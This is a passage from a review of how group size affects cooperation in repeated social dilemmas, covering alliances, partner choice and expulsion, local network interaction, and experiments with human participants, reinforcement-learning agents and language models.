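Generous strategies can be stable, meaning that no single player gains by abandoning them, only if patience is at least (n − r)(n − 1)/((n − 1)² + r − 1). The earlier calculation gave the same limit for the proportional rule. When r is 2, the limit is 0.71 in a group of five and 0.98 in a group of fifty.

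Many projects produce nothing until enough people contribute. Frieswijk, Govaert and Cao (2021), in *Exerting Control in Repeated Social Dilemmas with Thresholds*, analyse a public goods game in which the pool pays out only if at least m players contribute, where m is greater than one and less than the group size. No lone player can then act as an equalizer. In the group of three with r = 2 and m = 2, whatever the lone player does, the other two earn 0 if they both withhold, because one contribution is below the threshold, and at least 0.33 if they both contribute.

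The threshold also limits how generous a player can be. In the group of five with r = 2, a generous player can normally choose any slope of 0.375 or more, but with m = 4 the slope must be at least 0.75, which is much closer to fair. The limit on extortion tightens only if r is small relative to the threshold. In this group, the largest possible extortion factor stays at 2.67 with m = 3 and falls to just under 2 with m = 4.

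Losing control over the mean doesn't make cooperation harder here. When m is 4 and exactly three others contribute, the fifth player earns 0.6 by contributing and 0 by withholding. That player has a reason to contribute whether or not the others respond, so the game is no longer a strict social dilemma. The difficulty is getting the first three to contribute.

### What allies have to agree on

Allies must choose the same slope. Hilbe and colleagues prove that different slopes don't produce a single relation between the allies' mean payoff and the outsiders'. Allies may choose different baselines, in which case the alliance enforces the average. Players with fair strategies don't have to negotiate a common slope, because those who each happen to use proportional tit-for-tat already form a fair alliance. Extortionate and generous allies have to agree on how much to take or concede. Hilbe and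 colleagues left open how such alliances form.

Members also need a reason to stay. Generous strategies are stable only if the slope is at least (n − 2)/(n − 1), which is 0.75 in a group of five and 0.98 in a group of fifty, so in large groups they have to be almost fair. In *Evolutionary dynamics of zero-determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer games*, Chen, Wu and Wang (2021) simulated competition between generous players and unconditional defectors. As groups grew from two to five, generous players needed a larger population to prevail. In groups of ten, they died out at every population size from 10 to 1,000. The marginal return was fixed at 0.75, so Olson's shrinking share can't explain why generous players did worse in larger groups.

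An alliance that relies on strict replies has a different problem, which is that it tends to shrink to the minimum coalition unless its members can commit themselves to stopping when someone leaves. If three of five players contribute, each earns 0.2. When one leaves, the other two would lose money by continuing, so they stop and the one who left gets nothing. If four contribute, each earns 0.6, but one who leaves gets 1.2 as long as the other three continue. Those three still earn 0.2 each by continuing, so they can keep the fourth only if they are ready to give up that profit.

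With r fixed at 2, a coalition in a group of 1,000 needs at least 500 people. They must recognise each other's commitment and keep to it despite mistakes, which is much the same problem the original group faces. If the marginal return stays at 0.75 instead, two conditional cooperators can profit together in a group of any size, but in a group of 1,000 it would still take 250 fair allies to make contributing worthwhile for each of the other 750.

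## Partner choice: leaving, refusing and excluding

Without partner choice, an alliance has to be large because whatever its members withhold from one defector they also withhold from everybody else. Partner choice lets them withhold from the defector alone. If Ann and three others stop sharing with Ben but keep sharing with each other, Ben loses everything he was getting from them, and the four of them need not lose anything.

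Players can choose their partners by leaving a group, refusing to play with a particular person, or expelling someone. All three depend on a benefit that the group can keep from outsiders. Olson wrote about goods that can't feasibly be withheld. The residents of a smoggy town can shun a neighbour who drives during a pollution alert, but they can't keep the cleaner air from him.

### What each form requires

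Leaving is the least demanding option for a player, because Ann doesn't need to know who is free-riding, only that she would do better elsewhere. But her departure affects everyone in the group. Suppose Ben is the only free rider in a group of five with r = 2, so that he earns 1.6 a round and each contributor earns 0.6. If Ann moves to another group, Ben's payoff falls to 1.5 and the other three contributors' payoffs fall to 0.5. If she had stayed and withheld her contribution, all four would have lost 0.4. Leaving protects Ann, but it lowers Ben's payoff only slightly unless the other contributors leave too. If all four leave and start again without him, each earns 1 and he earns nothing, but then they have to agree on whom to leave behind, which amounts to expelling him.

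Refusing a partner is more precise than leaving the group, but it works only if the interaction divides into pairs. When the five-player game is played as separate two-player games, Ann can drop Ben and keep playing with the other three. To do so, she has to recognise him and either remember what he did or hear about it from someone else.

Refusal can also help cooperation get started, because two cooperators who find each other among defectors can keep playing together. *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma* cites models by Kitcher and by Schuessler in which cooperators who can refuse to play with past defectors invade a population of defectors. It also notes that defectors may benefit instead, depending on the structure of the population, the rules for choosing partners and the penalties for rejected offers.

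Expulsion works in a group that shares a common pool, but it requires more than leaving or refusing does. Members have to identify the defector, agree on that person's record and have the power to exclude them.

### Expelling one member instead of stopping for everyone

Suppose a group expels anyone who withholds, starting in the next round, and an expelled player earns 0 from then on. A defector then gets one round of free riding and nothing afterwards, as under the strictest threshold, so contributing is at least as good under the same condition:

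δ ≥ (n − r)/(r(n − 1))

This limit stays below 1/r in a group of any size. Expulsion deters a defector just as well as a complete shutdown does, but lets the others keep cooperating. In a group of 100 with r fixed at 1.5, the remaining 99 members each keep earning 0.5 a round after an expulsion, but would earn nothing after a shutdown. If one member would not contribute under any rule, expulsion limits the damage to one round, while a shutdown would end all future cooperation.

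Accidents make the difference much larger. In the next table, 5% of intended contributions again fail by accident and r is still 1.5. In the middle column, the whole group stops for good if the failures in one round exceed a limit that is chosen to suit each group size. In the last column, the group expels only the members who fail. The new figures follow from the definitions of the game and aren't published results.

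| Players | Rounds players must expect if everyone stops together | Rounds players must expect if the group expels individuals |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 13 | 3.0 |
| 21 | 87 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 1,600 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 141,000 | 3.3 |

When the penalty is individual, a player's own action always decides whether it stays in the group, however many accidents other people have.

Permanent expulsion is too harsh for a group like this, since half the members would be expelled by accident within 14 rounds. In the group of a hundred, a three-round suspension is enough to deter a player who expects about eight more rounds, and about 13% of the members are then suspended at any time.

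These figures apply when an expelled player has no good group to join. *Trust and Partner Selection in Social Networks* (2010) points out that in large populations cheaters may escape punishment by moving from partner to partner. In groups of five with r = 2, a defector who finds a new group of contributors every round earns 1.6 per round, while a loyal contributor earns 1. Preventing this requires either a record of the defector's behaviour that new groups can see or a waiting period before newcomers share in the benefits. Waiting one round cuts the defector's average to 0.8. In groups of a hundred with r = 1.5, the wait must be two rounds to bring the defector's average below a loyal contributor's earnings. Waiting periods need no records, but honest newcomers must wait too.

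### Why members would carry out an expulsion

If r stays the same when a member leaves, expelling a persistent free rider from the group of five raises each contributor's payoff from 0.6 to 1. If the marginal return stays at 0.4 instead, the contributors earn 0.6 with or without him. But if the defector has only lapsed and would contribute again, expelling him then lowers each contributor's payoff by 0.4 a round compared with keeping him. He can argue that everyone, including the people about to vote, would be better off forgiving him.

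Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989), in *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism*, asked whether a group of selfish players would expel a defector. In their model, each round begins with a vote in which any single member can expel any other for that round without penalty. The remaining members then choose whether to cooperate. Each additional cooperator makes every member better off. If everyone defects, each member gets the same amount whatever the group's size, and an expelled player gets less than that.

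A known last round normally makes cooperation unravel, but Hirshleifer and Rasmusen use it to make the threat of expulsion believable. Everyone will defect in the last round, so the group loses nothing by having one fewer member, and members are willing to expel whoever defected the round before. If being expelled means losing 2, then in the group of five with a marginal return of 0.4, a player who withholds in the next-to-last round gains 0.6 and loses 2 afterwards, so a patient player contributes.

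In earlier rounds, the group loses something by expelling a contributor. Members still vote for expulsion because their strategy, Banishment, also requires them to expel anyone who failed to vote against a defector or who voted against a member without cause. A member who fails to vote against a defector bears the penalty individually but shares the gain from keeping the defector with the whole group. If members are patient enough, everyone cooperates until the last round. The proof works for any number of members because no step depends on one member's share of a collective response.

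The argument depends on members being indifferent about expelling a defector in the last round. If they had to pay for it, as taxpayers pay for a prison, they would not do it, and cooperation would unravel. If they gained by it, say by seizing the defector's property, they would also expel members who had done nothing wrong. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen therefore add "a little morality", a slight satisfaction from punishing people who broke the rule. This outweighs small costs and rules out the other equilibrium, in which everyone defects and nobody votes. Without it, their result shows only that expulsion can sustain cooperation.

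Expulsion can enforce a harmful custom equally well. In one example, six people could each earn 100 a round by behaving sensibly, but a custom gives them only 25. Anyone who breaks the custom in the first of two rounds gets 40 and then loses 150 as an outcast. All six follow it and end up with 125 each over the two rounds instead of 200. The model also doesn't fit a cartel, because firms usually profit when a competitor disappears. A cartel that could expel its members would have to worry about members expelling each other without cause.

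### Partner choice among 4, 20 and 40 people

Wu, Balliet and colleagues (2020), in *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes*, tested partner choice at different group sizes. They assigned 1,132 American participants to groups of 4, 20 or 40 for a single round of a public goods game. Each participant had 20 tokens and either contributed all of them or kept them. The multiplier was 1.6 at every group size, so the marginal return fell from 0.4 in groups of 4 to 0.08 in groups of 20 and 0.04 in groups of 40.

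A third of the conditions were anonymous. In another third, participants knew that some or all of the others would see their decision and that each member would then choose a partner for a new task. Anyone whom nobody chose could not take part in the new task. In the remaining conditions, members could pay one token to take three from someone else.

Overall, 77% contributed in groups of four, 69% in groups of 20 and 73% in groups of 40. Only the drop from 4 to 20 was statistically significant. Both partner choice and punishment raised contributions, and Wu and colleagues conclude that they did so regardless of group size, because they found no significant interaction between group size and condition. But their regression estimates vary a good deal across group sizes. The table gives the odds of contributing relative to the anonymous condition, calculated from these estimates.

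| Group size | Partner choice | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 40 | 2.4 | 1.3 |

Partner choice shows no clear trend with group size. The estimated effect of punishment is much weaker in the larger groups than in groups of four, but the study was too small to tell whether this difference is due to chance (p = 0.08 for groups of 40 compared with groups of four). The study provides stronger evidence that partner choice works in larger groups than that punishment does.

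Partner choice might keep working in larger groups partly because each member picks one partner, so there is one pick per member whatever the group's size. The reward for a good reputation doesn't shrink as the group grows, and a contributor may receive the picks that would have gone to defectors.

The experiment also left out most of what makes reputation difficult in a large group. Participants chose among three hypothetical members with known decisions, even in groups of 40, so they never had to keep track of 39 people. They played only once, for tiny stakes. In a companion study with the same kind of payment, 20 tokens gave a 1% chance of winning $2. Wu and colleagues also suspect that less cooperative people were more likely to drop out of the largest groups, which would make those groups look more cooperative than they were.

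### When players can't recognise or choose each other

Duffy and Xie (2016), in *Group size and cooperation among strangers*, randomly divided 12 players into new groups of two, three or six in every round, so players couldn't choose their partners. A player who meets a defector can't avoid or punish that person later, so the strongest response available is to defect against everybody from then on. Each person who sees this does the same, until cooperation collapses across the whole population.

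Cooperation collapses sooner in larger groups. If one player defects in a group of six, the other five defect in the next round, and after that round the chance that anyone has still not met a defector is 1 in 462. In pairs, defection takes at least four rounds to reach everyone, and the games lasted only four rounds on average.

Most participants played with 11 robots that they knew followed this strategy. Full cooperation paid each player 1 a round at every group size. In the sessions that compared pairs with groups of six, defecting paid 0.5 more. By Duffy and Xie's calculation, following the robots' strategy is worthwhile if defecting pays at most 0.40 more in pairs or 0.65 more in groups of six. The participants cooperated in 36% of rounds in pairs and 80% in groups of six. A higher marginal return can't explain the difference, because each co-player's cooperation was worth less in the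 larger groups.

The result did not hold when the population included other people. When two participants shared the population with ten robots, they cooperated in 42% of rounds in groups of six. With six participants and six robots, they cooperated in 6% of rounds in one session and 10% in another. Each condition had only a handful of independent populations, but the drop is very large. Duffy and Xie attribute the drop to uncertainty about what the other people would do.

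### Learning agents that choose partners

The best-known experiment with learning agents is in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019). Each selfish learner picks a partner for a round of the prisoner's dilemma after seeing what every other agent did last time, and the chosen agent can't refuse. When the experimenters paired agents at random instead, every agent learned to defect.

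When agents could choose their partners, they also defected at first. After about 2,500 episodes, they had learned to pick agents that had cooperated, mainly to exploit them. Being picked gave those agents extra games, some of them with other cooperators. At about 5,000 episodes, agents began to defect against exploiters, and after about 15,000, most agents cooperated, usually by copying their partner's last move.

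Mutual cooperation gave each agent a payoff of 3, mutual defection gave each 1, and a cooperator exploited by a defector got 0, the same as an agent that sat out, so being chosen could never leave an agent worse off than sitting out. If exploited cooperators had lost points instead, a good record would have been a liability, because it would have attracted exploiters in the second phase.

Leung and Turrini (2024) studied agents that learn when to leave a partner. In later work of this kind, agents learned to use a rule called out-for-tat, under which a pair stays together only if both cooperated. In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) explain mathematically why this rule helps. Each of their agents cooperates with a probability that it adjusts by trial and error, and it can respond to a partner only by leaving. An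 agent loses c when it cooperates and gains b when its partner does.

An agent that defects always gets a new partner drawn at random. One that cooperates gets to keep a partner that cooperated, and such a partner is more likely than average to cooperate again. How much more likely depends on how much agents differ. Over two rounds, the gain from cooperating is:

b × (variance of the agents' cooperation rates) − 2c

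If every agent cooperates half the time, the variance is zero, and there is no benefit to keeping a partner because the next one would cooperate just as often. If half the agents cooperate 90% of the time and the rest 10%, the variance is 0.16, and cooperating is worthwhile if b is more than 12.5 times c. The variance can't exceed 1/4, so b must be at least eight times c, though longer episodes lower this minimum. Russell and colleagues prove that cooperation rises if the population starts out varied enough, but doesn't become universal. If agents always stay or always switch, they all end up defecting.

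The same reasoning can be extended from these two-player games to larger groups. Suppose agents stay in a group of n only if everyone in it cooperated, and let b be the benefit when all co-players cooperate. The variance term is then multiplied by μⁿ⁻², where μ is the average cooperation rate. If μ is one half, the term falls to an eighth of its two-player value in groups of five and to 1/256 in groups of ten, because groups in which everyone cooperated are rare. If agents could keep the co-players that cooperated and replace only the others, the term would be the same at every group size. Neither calculation is published, but together they separate the effect of leaving a group from that of excluding a member.

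Language models have so far done less well with reputations. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 in four social dilemmas under different rules. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), the models scored 0.07 in single rounds and 0.59 when they met the same co-players repeatedly. They scored 0.32 when they met new co-players each round and could see those players' recent record. Adding information about whom those players had faced lowered the score to 0.23.

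The language models cooperated less with a player that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no history. They also couldn't choose their partners, so a player's record didn't affect who played with it. The study therefore tests how the models use reputation when deciding how to treat a co-player, but leaves open how well they would choose one.

None of these studies of learning agents or language models tests group size. The learners play in pairs, and Tewolde and colleagues' only larger game has three players.

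### Records and false accusations

Personal records become less useful as the population grows. If everyone has 200 meetings with random partners, any two people meet about 22 times in a population of ten but about twice in a population of a hundred. *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Dynamics of Cooperation in Small Groups* (Phelps, 2016) describes shared reputations as the alternative, because players can use them to judge someone they have never met. In its model, reciprocity based on personal records and reciprocity based on reputation both persist in groups of intermediate size.

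A shared record is also far smaller than separate private ones. If a hundred people each keep notes on everyone else, they need 9,900 entries in total, while a public list needs a hundred. People who only meet a few fixed neighbours can manage without the list. But a mistake in a public list affects everyone who relies on it.

How a group handles accusations matters more as the group grows. Suppose each member independently has a 10% chance of noticing a defection and a 1% chance of wrongly believing that a contributor defected.

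| Group size | Accusers needed | Chance of expelling a defector | Chance of expelling a contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 34% | 4% |
| 100 | 1 | nearly 100% | 63% |
| 100 | 5 | 97% | 0.3% |

In Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's main model, one accusation is enough to expel a member. If observers were fallible, a large group using this rule would soon expel most of its honest members. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen note that a majority rule would work as well in their model, where everyone sees everything. With fallible observers, a majority rule can make a large group more accurate than a small one because it has more witnesses, but only if members judge for themselves. If all the accusers heard the same rumour, the group has no more evidence than if one of them had spoken.

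## Local interaction: few neighbours inside a large population

A town of 10,000 people can contain thousands of small dilemmas. If Ann and the two households next door share a drainage ditch, and only they benefit from keeping it clear, the dilemma still involves three households when the town's population doubles. A dilemma over clean air grows with the town because everyone breathes the air, but Ann can still stop doing favours for a neighbour who drives during a smog alert.

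Both examples involve local interaction, in which each player meets only a few fixed neighbours out of a large population. The dilemma over the ditch is itself local, while the one over the air covers the whole town. In the air example, neighbours can reward or punish each other through their separate dealings.

### When the dilemma itself is local

Suppose each player has k neighbours and, for each one, can give up c so that the neighbour receives b. A player who can treat every neighbour separately can play tit-for-tat with each one. Cooperation is then worthwhile if δb is at least c, whatever the values of k and the population size.

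If a player has to make the same move towards all her neighbours, she faces a group problem again, but the group is only as large as her neighbourhood. Under the proportional rule, her cooperation raises each neighbour's probability of cooperating by 1/k, where k is the number of neighbours each player has. With four neighbours, the increase is 0.25, the same as in a group of five, even if the population is 10,000.

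A player with k neighbours gives up ck by cooperating, and in the next round her neighbours together return one extra act of cooperation, which is worth b to her. If that were her only return, she would need b/c to be at least k/δ. But her neighbours' neighbours also respond, and some of the extra cooperation reaches her in later rounds. With a patience δ of 0.9, this lowers the required ratio from 2.2 to 1.6 on a large ring, where everyone has two neighbours, and from 4.4 to 2.9 on a large square grid, where everyone has four. These figures follow from the definitions and aren't published results.

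### Clusters that spread by imitation

The number of neighbours also matters, for a different reason, in the best-known result about cooperation on networks. *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) models a population in which each individual either always cooperates with all its neighbours or always defects. When a random individual dies, its neighbours compete to fill the empty place with their own strategy, and those with higher payoffs are slightly more likely to win.

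They asked whether a single cooperator has a better chance of taking over the population than it would if payoffs made no difference. In a large population, it does if:

b/c > k

Strategies spread only between neighbours, so cooperators tend to live next to other cooperators. Ohtsuki and colleagues calculated that when a cooperator and a defector compete for the same empty place, the cooperator has, on average, one more cooperating neighbour. It therefore receives b more than the defector, but loses ck by helping its k neighbours. With four neighbours and c = 1, the cooperator has the advantage if b is above 4.

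The result depends on how strategies replace each other:

| How strategies change | Ratio b/c that favours cooperation |
|---|---|
| A random individual dies, and its neighbours compete for the place | More than k |
| A random individual keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour's, with better-paid strategies more likely to win | More than k + 2 |
| An individual reproduces, more often if it is better paid, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour | No ratio is high enough |

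Cooperation fails under the last procedure because the competitors are next to each other. The defector therefore has the cooperator as a neighbour, which cancels out the cooperator's advantage of one extra cooperating neighbour. Both receive the same benefits on average, but only the cooperator bears the cost of cooperating.

Ohtsuki and colleagues checked the rule in simulations of 100 and 500 individuals on several kinds of network. A ratio above k was necessary for cooperation to have the advantage, but not always sufficient, especially on irregular networks with many ties. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) extends this approach to networks in which some ties are stronger than others, replacing k with an "effective degree". Someone with fifty acquaintances and three close friends may have an effective number of neighbours much closer to three than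 to fifty. *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs* (Peña, Wu and colleagues, 2016) covers games with more than two players under the first procedure in the table. Its approximations suggest that network structure promotes a large class of cooperative behaviour in these games too.

Players in this model have no influence over each other in the sense used here. A cooperator gives its neighbours the same benefit whether they cooperate or not, so they have no selfish reason to cooperate in return. An individual free to choose its strategy would save ck by defecting, however large b was. Cooperation spreads because cooperators cluster and benefit each other, much as relatives do in Boyd and Richerson's model. Ohtsuki and colleagues make the same comparison, treating 1/k as the equivalent of relatedness.

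### People and language models on fixed networks

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) tested the rule with people in *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation*. Participants sat on a virtual ring with two, four or six neighbours (k), and in each round they made one choice that applied to all their neighbours. The ratio of benefit to cost (b/c) was also two, four or six. Cooperation stayed high when b/c was greater than k. It decayed when b/c was lower, or when the experimenters shuffled the players between rounds.

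This fits the prediction, but it doesn't show that imitation was responsible. The participants met the same neighbours for many rounds and saw what each had done, so they could also reciprocate. A higher b/c and fewer neighbours make reciprocity more worthwhile too, as the calculation for the proportional rule shows.

Other experiments found that the network had less effect. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) analysed the decisions of 400 people on square grids that either stayed fixed or changed after every interaction. They note that such experiments find substantially less cooperation than spatial models predict.

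A much larger experiment by Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues put 625 people on a grid and 604 on a network in which players had 2 to 16 neighbours. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026). They tried nine models on the grid and chose Meta's Llama 4 for the rest of the study because its average cooperation was closest to people's. The table gives the average share of rounds in which players cooperated.

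| Network | People, fixed neighbours | People, changing neighbours | Llama 4, fixed neighbours | Llama 4, changing neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 36.8% | 29.2% | 29.1% | 23.8% |
| Uneven numbers of neighbours | 40.5% | 32.2% | 31.4% | 36.1% |

Fixed neighbours raised human cooperation by about eight percentage points on both networks. They raised Llama 4's cooperation on the grid but lowered it on the uneven network. Llama 4 also responded to its neighbours' behaviour differently than people did, so similar average cooperation rates don't imply similar reciprocity.

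In *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*, Han, Battu and colleagues (2024) used the design of Rand and colleagues to test two OpenAI models that are now old. With eight players, two neighbours each and a benefit-to-cost ratio of six, people cooperate more on a fixed ring than in a mixed population, but GPT-4 cooperated less. It may already have been inclined to cooperate with strangers, in which case reciprocity could add little cooperation and a neighbour's defection could reduce it more.

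### How far influence travels

Ann's behaviour can affect people she never meets, because her neighbours have neighbours of their own. Suppose everyone has five neighbours and uses the proportional rule. One extra contribution from Ann raises each neighbour's probability of contributing in the next round by 0.2. For a person two steps away, who shares one neighbour with her, the probability rises by 0.04 in the round after that. For a person three steps away, connected to her by a single path, it rises by 0.008 one round later.

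Ann's total influence doesn't shrink in the same way. The expected number of extra contributions across the whole network remains one each round. But these contributions spread over more and more people, and most of the benefit goes to players who aren't her neighbours. She has less and less reason to care about the effect, and she can't direct it at a particular person.

Experimental evidence on distant influence is conflicting. *Cooperative Behavior Cascades in Human Social Networks* (Fowler and Christakis, 2010) reported that influence in a public goods game spreads up to three steps. The results suggested that each extra contribution in the first round was tripled over the course of the experiment through its influence on other players.

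Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, found that cooperation had positive effects only on direct neighbours. Twenty-four people played ten rounds, and each contribution was split between the contributor and five neighbours. They compared five networks, ranging from four separate groups of six to a random network. Average contributions did not differ significantly between networks, although many theorists expect tight groups to do better because neighbours who also know each other can reinforce each other's cooperation.

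Suri and Watts then added artificial players who contributed everything or nothing. Participants lowered their contributions in response to low contributors as readily as they raised them in response to high ones. Tight groups can therefore reinforce both defection and cooperation, which may be why they had no overall advantage. An effect as small as 0.04 would be hard to detect among 24 people, so the study doesn't rule out weak influence at a distance.

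### Learning agents with few neighbours

In a local dilemma, a learner has fewer co-players to distinguish from noise. Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, tested how many neighbours are best for this. They placed 2,500 agents on a square grid and gave each between 1 and 12 neighbours. The agents used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward from each action in each situation. Here the situation was the number of neighbours who cooperated in the previous round.

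After two million rounds, agents with three neighbours cooperated most, although even they defected more often than they cooperated. Agents with one neighbour cooperated almost only when exploring at random. Agents with twelve neighbours typically cooperated for a single round before defecting again.

The payoffs were equivalent to giving up 0.1 so that a neighbour gains 1.1, a ratio of 11. Under the rule of Ohtsuki and colleagues, cooperation should have had the advantage with up to ten neighbours. It peaked at three, which shows that a rule about the spread of unconditional strategies is a poor guide to the behaviour of agents that learn for themselves.

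Ku and colleagues attribute the decline in cooperation in larger neighbourhoods to the difficulty of learning. An agent with three neighbours must learn eight values, while one with twelve must learn 26, many of them for situations that rarely occur. A higher learning rate lowered the peak but raised cooperation in large neighbourhoods, which supports this explanation. Each neighbour's reply is also weaker in a larger neighbourhood. When the agents gave the next round a weight of 0.7 or less, cooperation was negligible for every number of neighbours.

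The low result for a single neighbour may also have arisen because most agents were responding to a neighbour that wasn't responding to them. Tit-for-tat works in the two-player game, where each player responds to the other. In this model, each agent drew its own neighbours, starting with the four nearest positions. If these draws were independent, an agent with one neighbour had only a one-in-four chance that this neighbour had also chosen it.

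Ku and colleagues found a similar peak, at four neighbours, on networks where ties are mutual and a few agents have very many neighbours. The agents with the most neighbours almost always defected, whereas in models where players imitate successful neighbours, such agents usually sustain cooperation.

Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, also found more defection in denser networks. They tested 32 agents that learned with neural networks on 300 networks of three kinds, with a benefit five times the cost. In each interaction, an agent played a random neighbour and saw only that neighbour's last action, which might have been towards someone else. On networks that linked agents at random, most runs ended in complete mutual defection once the chance of a link between any two agents was above 0.2 (about six neighbours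 per agent).

The average path length between agents also affected defection. On another kind of network, the experimenters kept the average number of neighbours at four but replaced some local ties with random ones, which shortened the average path. Mutual defection stayed below 60% of interactions when this path was longer than 3.5 steps, but could exceed 90% when it was shorter than 3. Son and colleagues think defection spread faster through the shorter paths. The agents' limited information could contribute, because an agent that defects to punish one neighbour then looks like a defector to the next.

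Son and colleagues also let every agent choose partners from the whole population and tested whether knowing an opponent's identity helps. When agents saw only one past action, those that also knew their opponent's identity cooperated mutually in less than 30% of interactions, significantly less than those that didn't. A defector only had to learn to exploit the partner it had chosen, while a popular cooperator had to learn to retaliate against each exploiter separately. When agents saw five or ten past actions, mutual cooperation rose above 50%, and knowing identities no longer made a significant difference.

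Local structure can lower welfare even when nobody stops cooperating. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, placed 448 permanent cooperators and 192 permanent defectors on a ring of 64 patches. Cooperators produced a good that everyone nearby consumed and that spread slowly to neighbouring patches. The agents used Q-learning only to decide whether to stay or move to the next patch, based on conditions in their own patch and the two beside it.

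Cooperators learned to move towards patches with more of the good, so they gathered in clusters. The table shows average results over ten training runs.

| Who learned | Benefit from the good | Cost of crowding | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random movement) | 2,998 | 352 | 2,199 |
| Defectors only | 2,997 | 344 | 2,205 |
| Cooperators only | 3,066 | 858 | 1,759 |
| Both, at the same rate | 3,001 | 576 | 1,977 |
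| Both, cooperators four times as fast | 3,014 | 967 | 1,599 |

Clustering hardly changed the benefit from the good but greatly increased crowding. Under the payoff formula, an agent that joins a crowded patch reduces the others' combined payoff by about as much as crowding reduces its own. The agents' movement therefore created a second social dilemma. When Zhang and Zhao penalised agents during training for the crowding they caused, much of the lost welfare returned. The experiment doesn't test reciprocity, because cooperators couldn't withhold anything and agents couldn't see who was a defector.

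### A shared good with local ties

Having few neighbours can let players withhold something from one person at a time, though it doesn't shrink the dilemma when everyone shares the good. Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Think global, act local* with 646 people in groups of 17 to 60, with an average of 39.

Each of the 20 rounds had two stages. First, every participant received 20 units and decided how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters doubled the contributions and divided them equally among the group. Then each participant played a prisoner's dilemma with each of two neighbours on a ring, who stayed the same throughout. A participant could pay 6 units to give a neighbour 18, and could choose differently for each neighbour.

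In the treatment condition, participants saw what their neighbours had put into the pool before deciding whether to cooperate with them in the pair games. Participants in the control condition didn't see this, so they couldn't use those games to respond to free riding. Nobody in either condition learned the group's total.

Contributions to the pool were 5.7 units higher on average in the treatment than in the control. They fell by about 0.35 units a round in the control but did not decline significantly in the treatment. Overall, participants cooperated about equally often in the pair games in both conditions. However, treatment participants cooperated 20 percentage points less than control participants with neighbours who had contributed less than they themselves had, and about equally with neighbours who had contributed at least as much. The incentive therefore came from withholding help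 rather than from giving extra help to generous neighbours.

Low contributors gave about 2 units more in the next round when both neighbours withheld help from them, but one neighbour withholding help had no detectable effect. High contributors tended to cut their contributions less when more of their neighbours cooperated with them. In the control, neither group adjusted its contributions in this way.

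### Why two neighbours can be enough

Free riding saves a player c(1 − r/n) in a round, where c is a full contribution. If each of two neighbours can withhold a benefit of b, they can deter it if:

2b ≥ c(1 − r/n)

In a group of 39 with r = 2, a player who keeps all 20 units gains 19.0. The free rider loses only 1.0 if a neighbour responds by withholding 20 units from the pool, but 18 if the neighbour withholds help in the pair game, and 36 if both neighbours do. Neighbours also respond in the same round, so the deterrent effect doesn't depend on patience.

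As the group grows, the saving from free riding rises towards 20 but never exceeds it, so Olson's falling share raises the required penalty only slightly. The two neighbours can still withhold 36. If the free rider responds by ending cooperation with both, it saves the 6 units it was contributing to each but still loses a net 24 a round, which is more than it gains by free riding. In a group of 39, one neighbour can't impose a large enough penalty, because the free rider loses only 18, or 12 if it stops cooperating with that neighbour in return.

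This matches the finding that only joint withholding changed behaviour, but participants responded less strongly than the condition assumes. A neighbour who had cooperated in the previous pair game was 34 percentage points more likely to receive help if they had contributed at least as much as the other player. With two such neighbours, this difference is worth about 12 units, enough to make a contribution of 13 worthwhile but not one of 20. Hauser and colleagues suggest that participants also wanted others to see them as cooperators.

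In the first experiment, larger groups contributed no less than smaller ones, but there were too few groups for this result to be conclusive. Hauser and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with a pool shared by 1,000 people, in which each participant had only one partner in the pair game. Contributions were 1.5 units higher in the treatment than in the control. They fell by 0.14 units a round in the control but did not decline significantly in the treatment.

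The smaller difference is consistent with the payoffs, since a full free rider saves almost 20 units and one partner can withhold only 18. A single partner could still make a partial contribution worthwhile. The control had also changed, because participants now saw what one random member of the group had contributed. This rules out simply seeing someone's contribution as the explanation for the treatment's effect, but makes the two experiments harder to compare.

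Stable ties probably matter as well. Hauser and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which being able to target one other person failed to sustain contributions, even in groups of five. The experimenters reshuffled the groups every round, so nobody had a continuing relationship to lose.

### Pockets that local ties don't reach

Neighbours can discipline each other only if enough of them contribute. Suppose contributors on a large ring withhold help from free riders, but free riders do not withhold it from each other. Free riding saves almost 20 in a large group. A free rider between two contributors loses 36, so it stops free riding. Two adjacent free riders each have only one contributing neighbour and lose 18, which is less than they save. In a row of three, the middle one loses nothing because neither of its neighbours contributes.

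If a tenth of the population free-rides at random, 81% of players have two contributing neighbours, compared with 25% if half free-ride. Local ties can therefore keep contributions high more easily than they can raise them from a low level. More ties would help, because two contributing neighbours would still be enough. With four neighbours each, 69% of players have at least two who contribute when half the population free-rides. But each additional tie works only if the pair would otherwise cooperate and can see each other's contributions to the pool.

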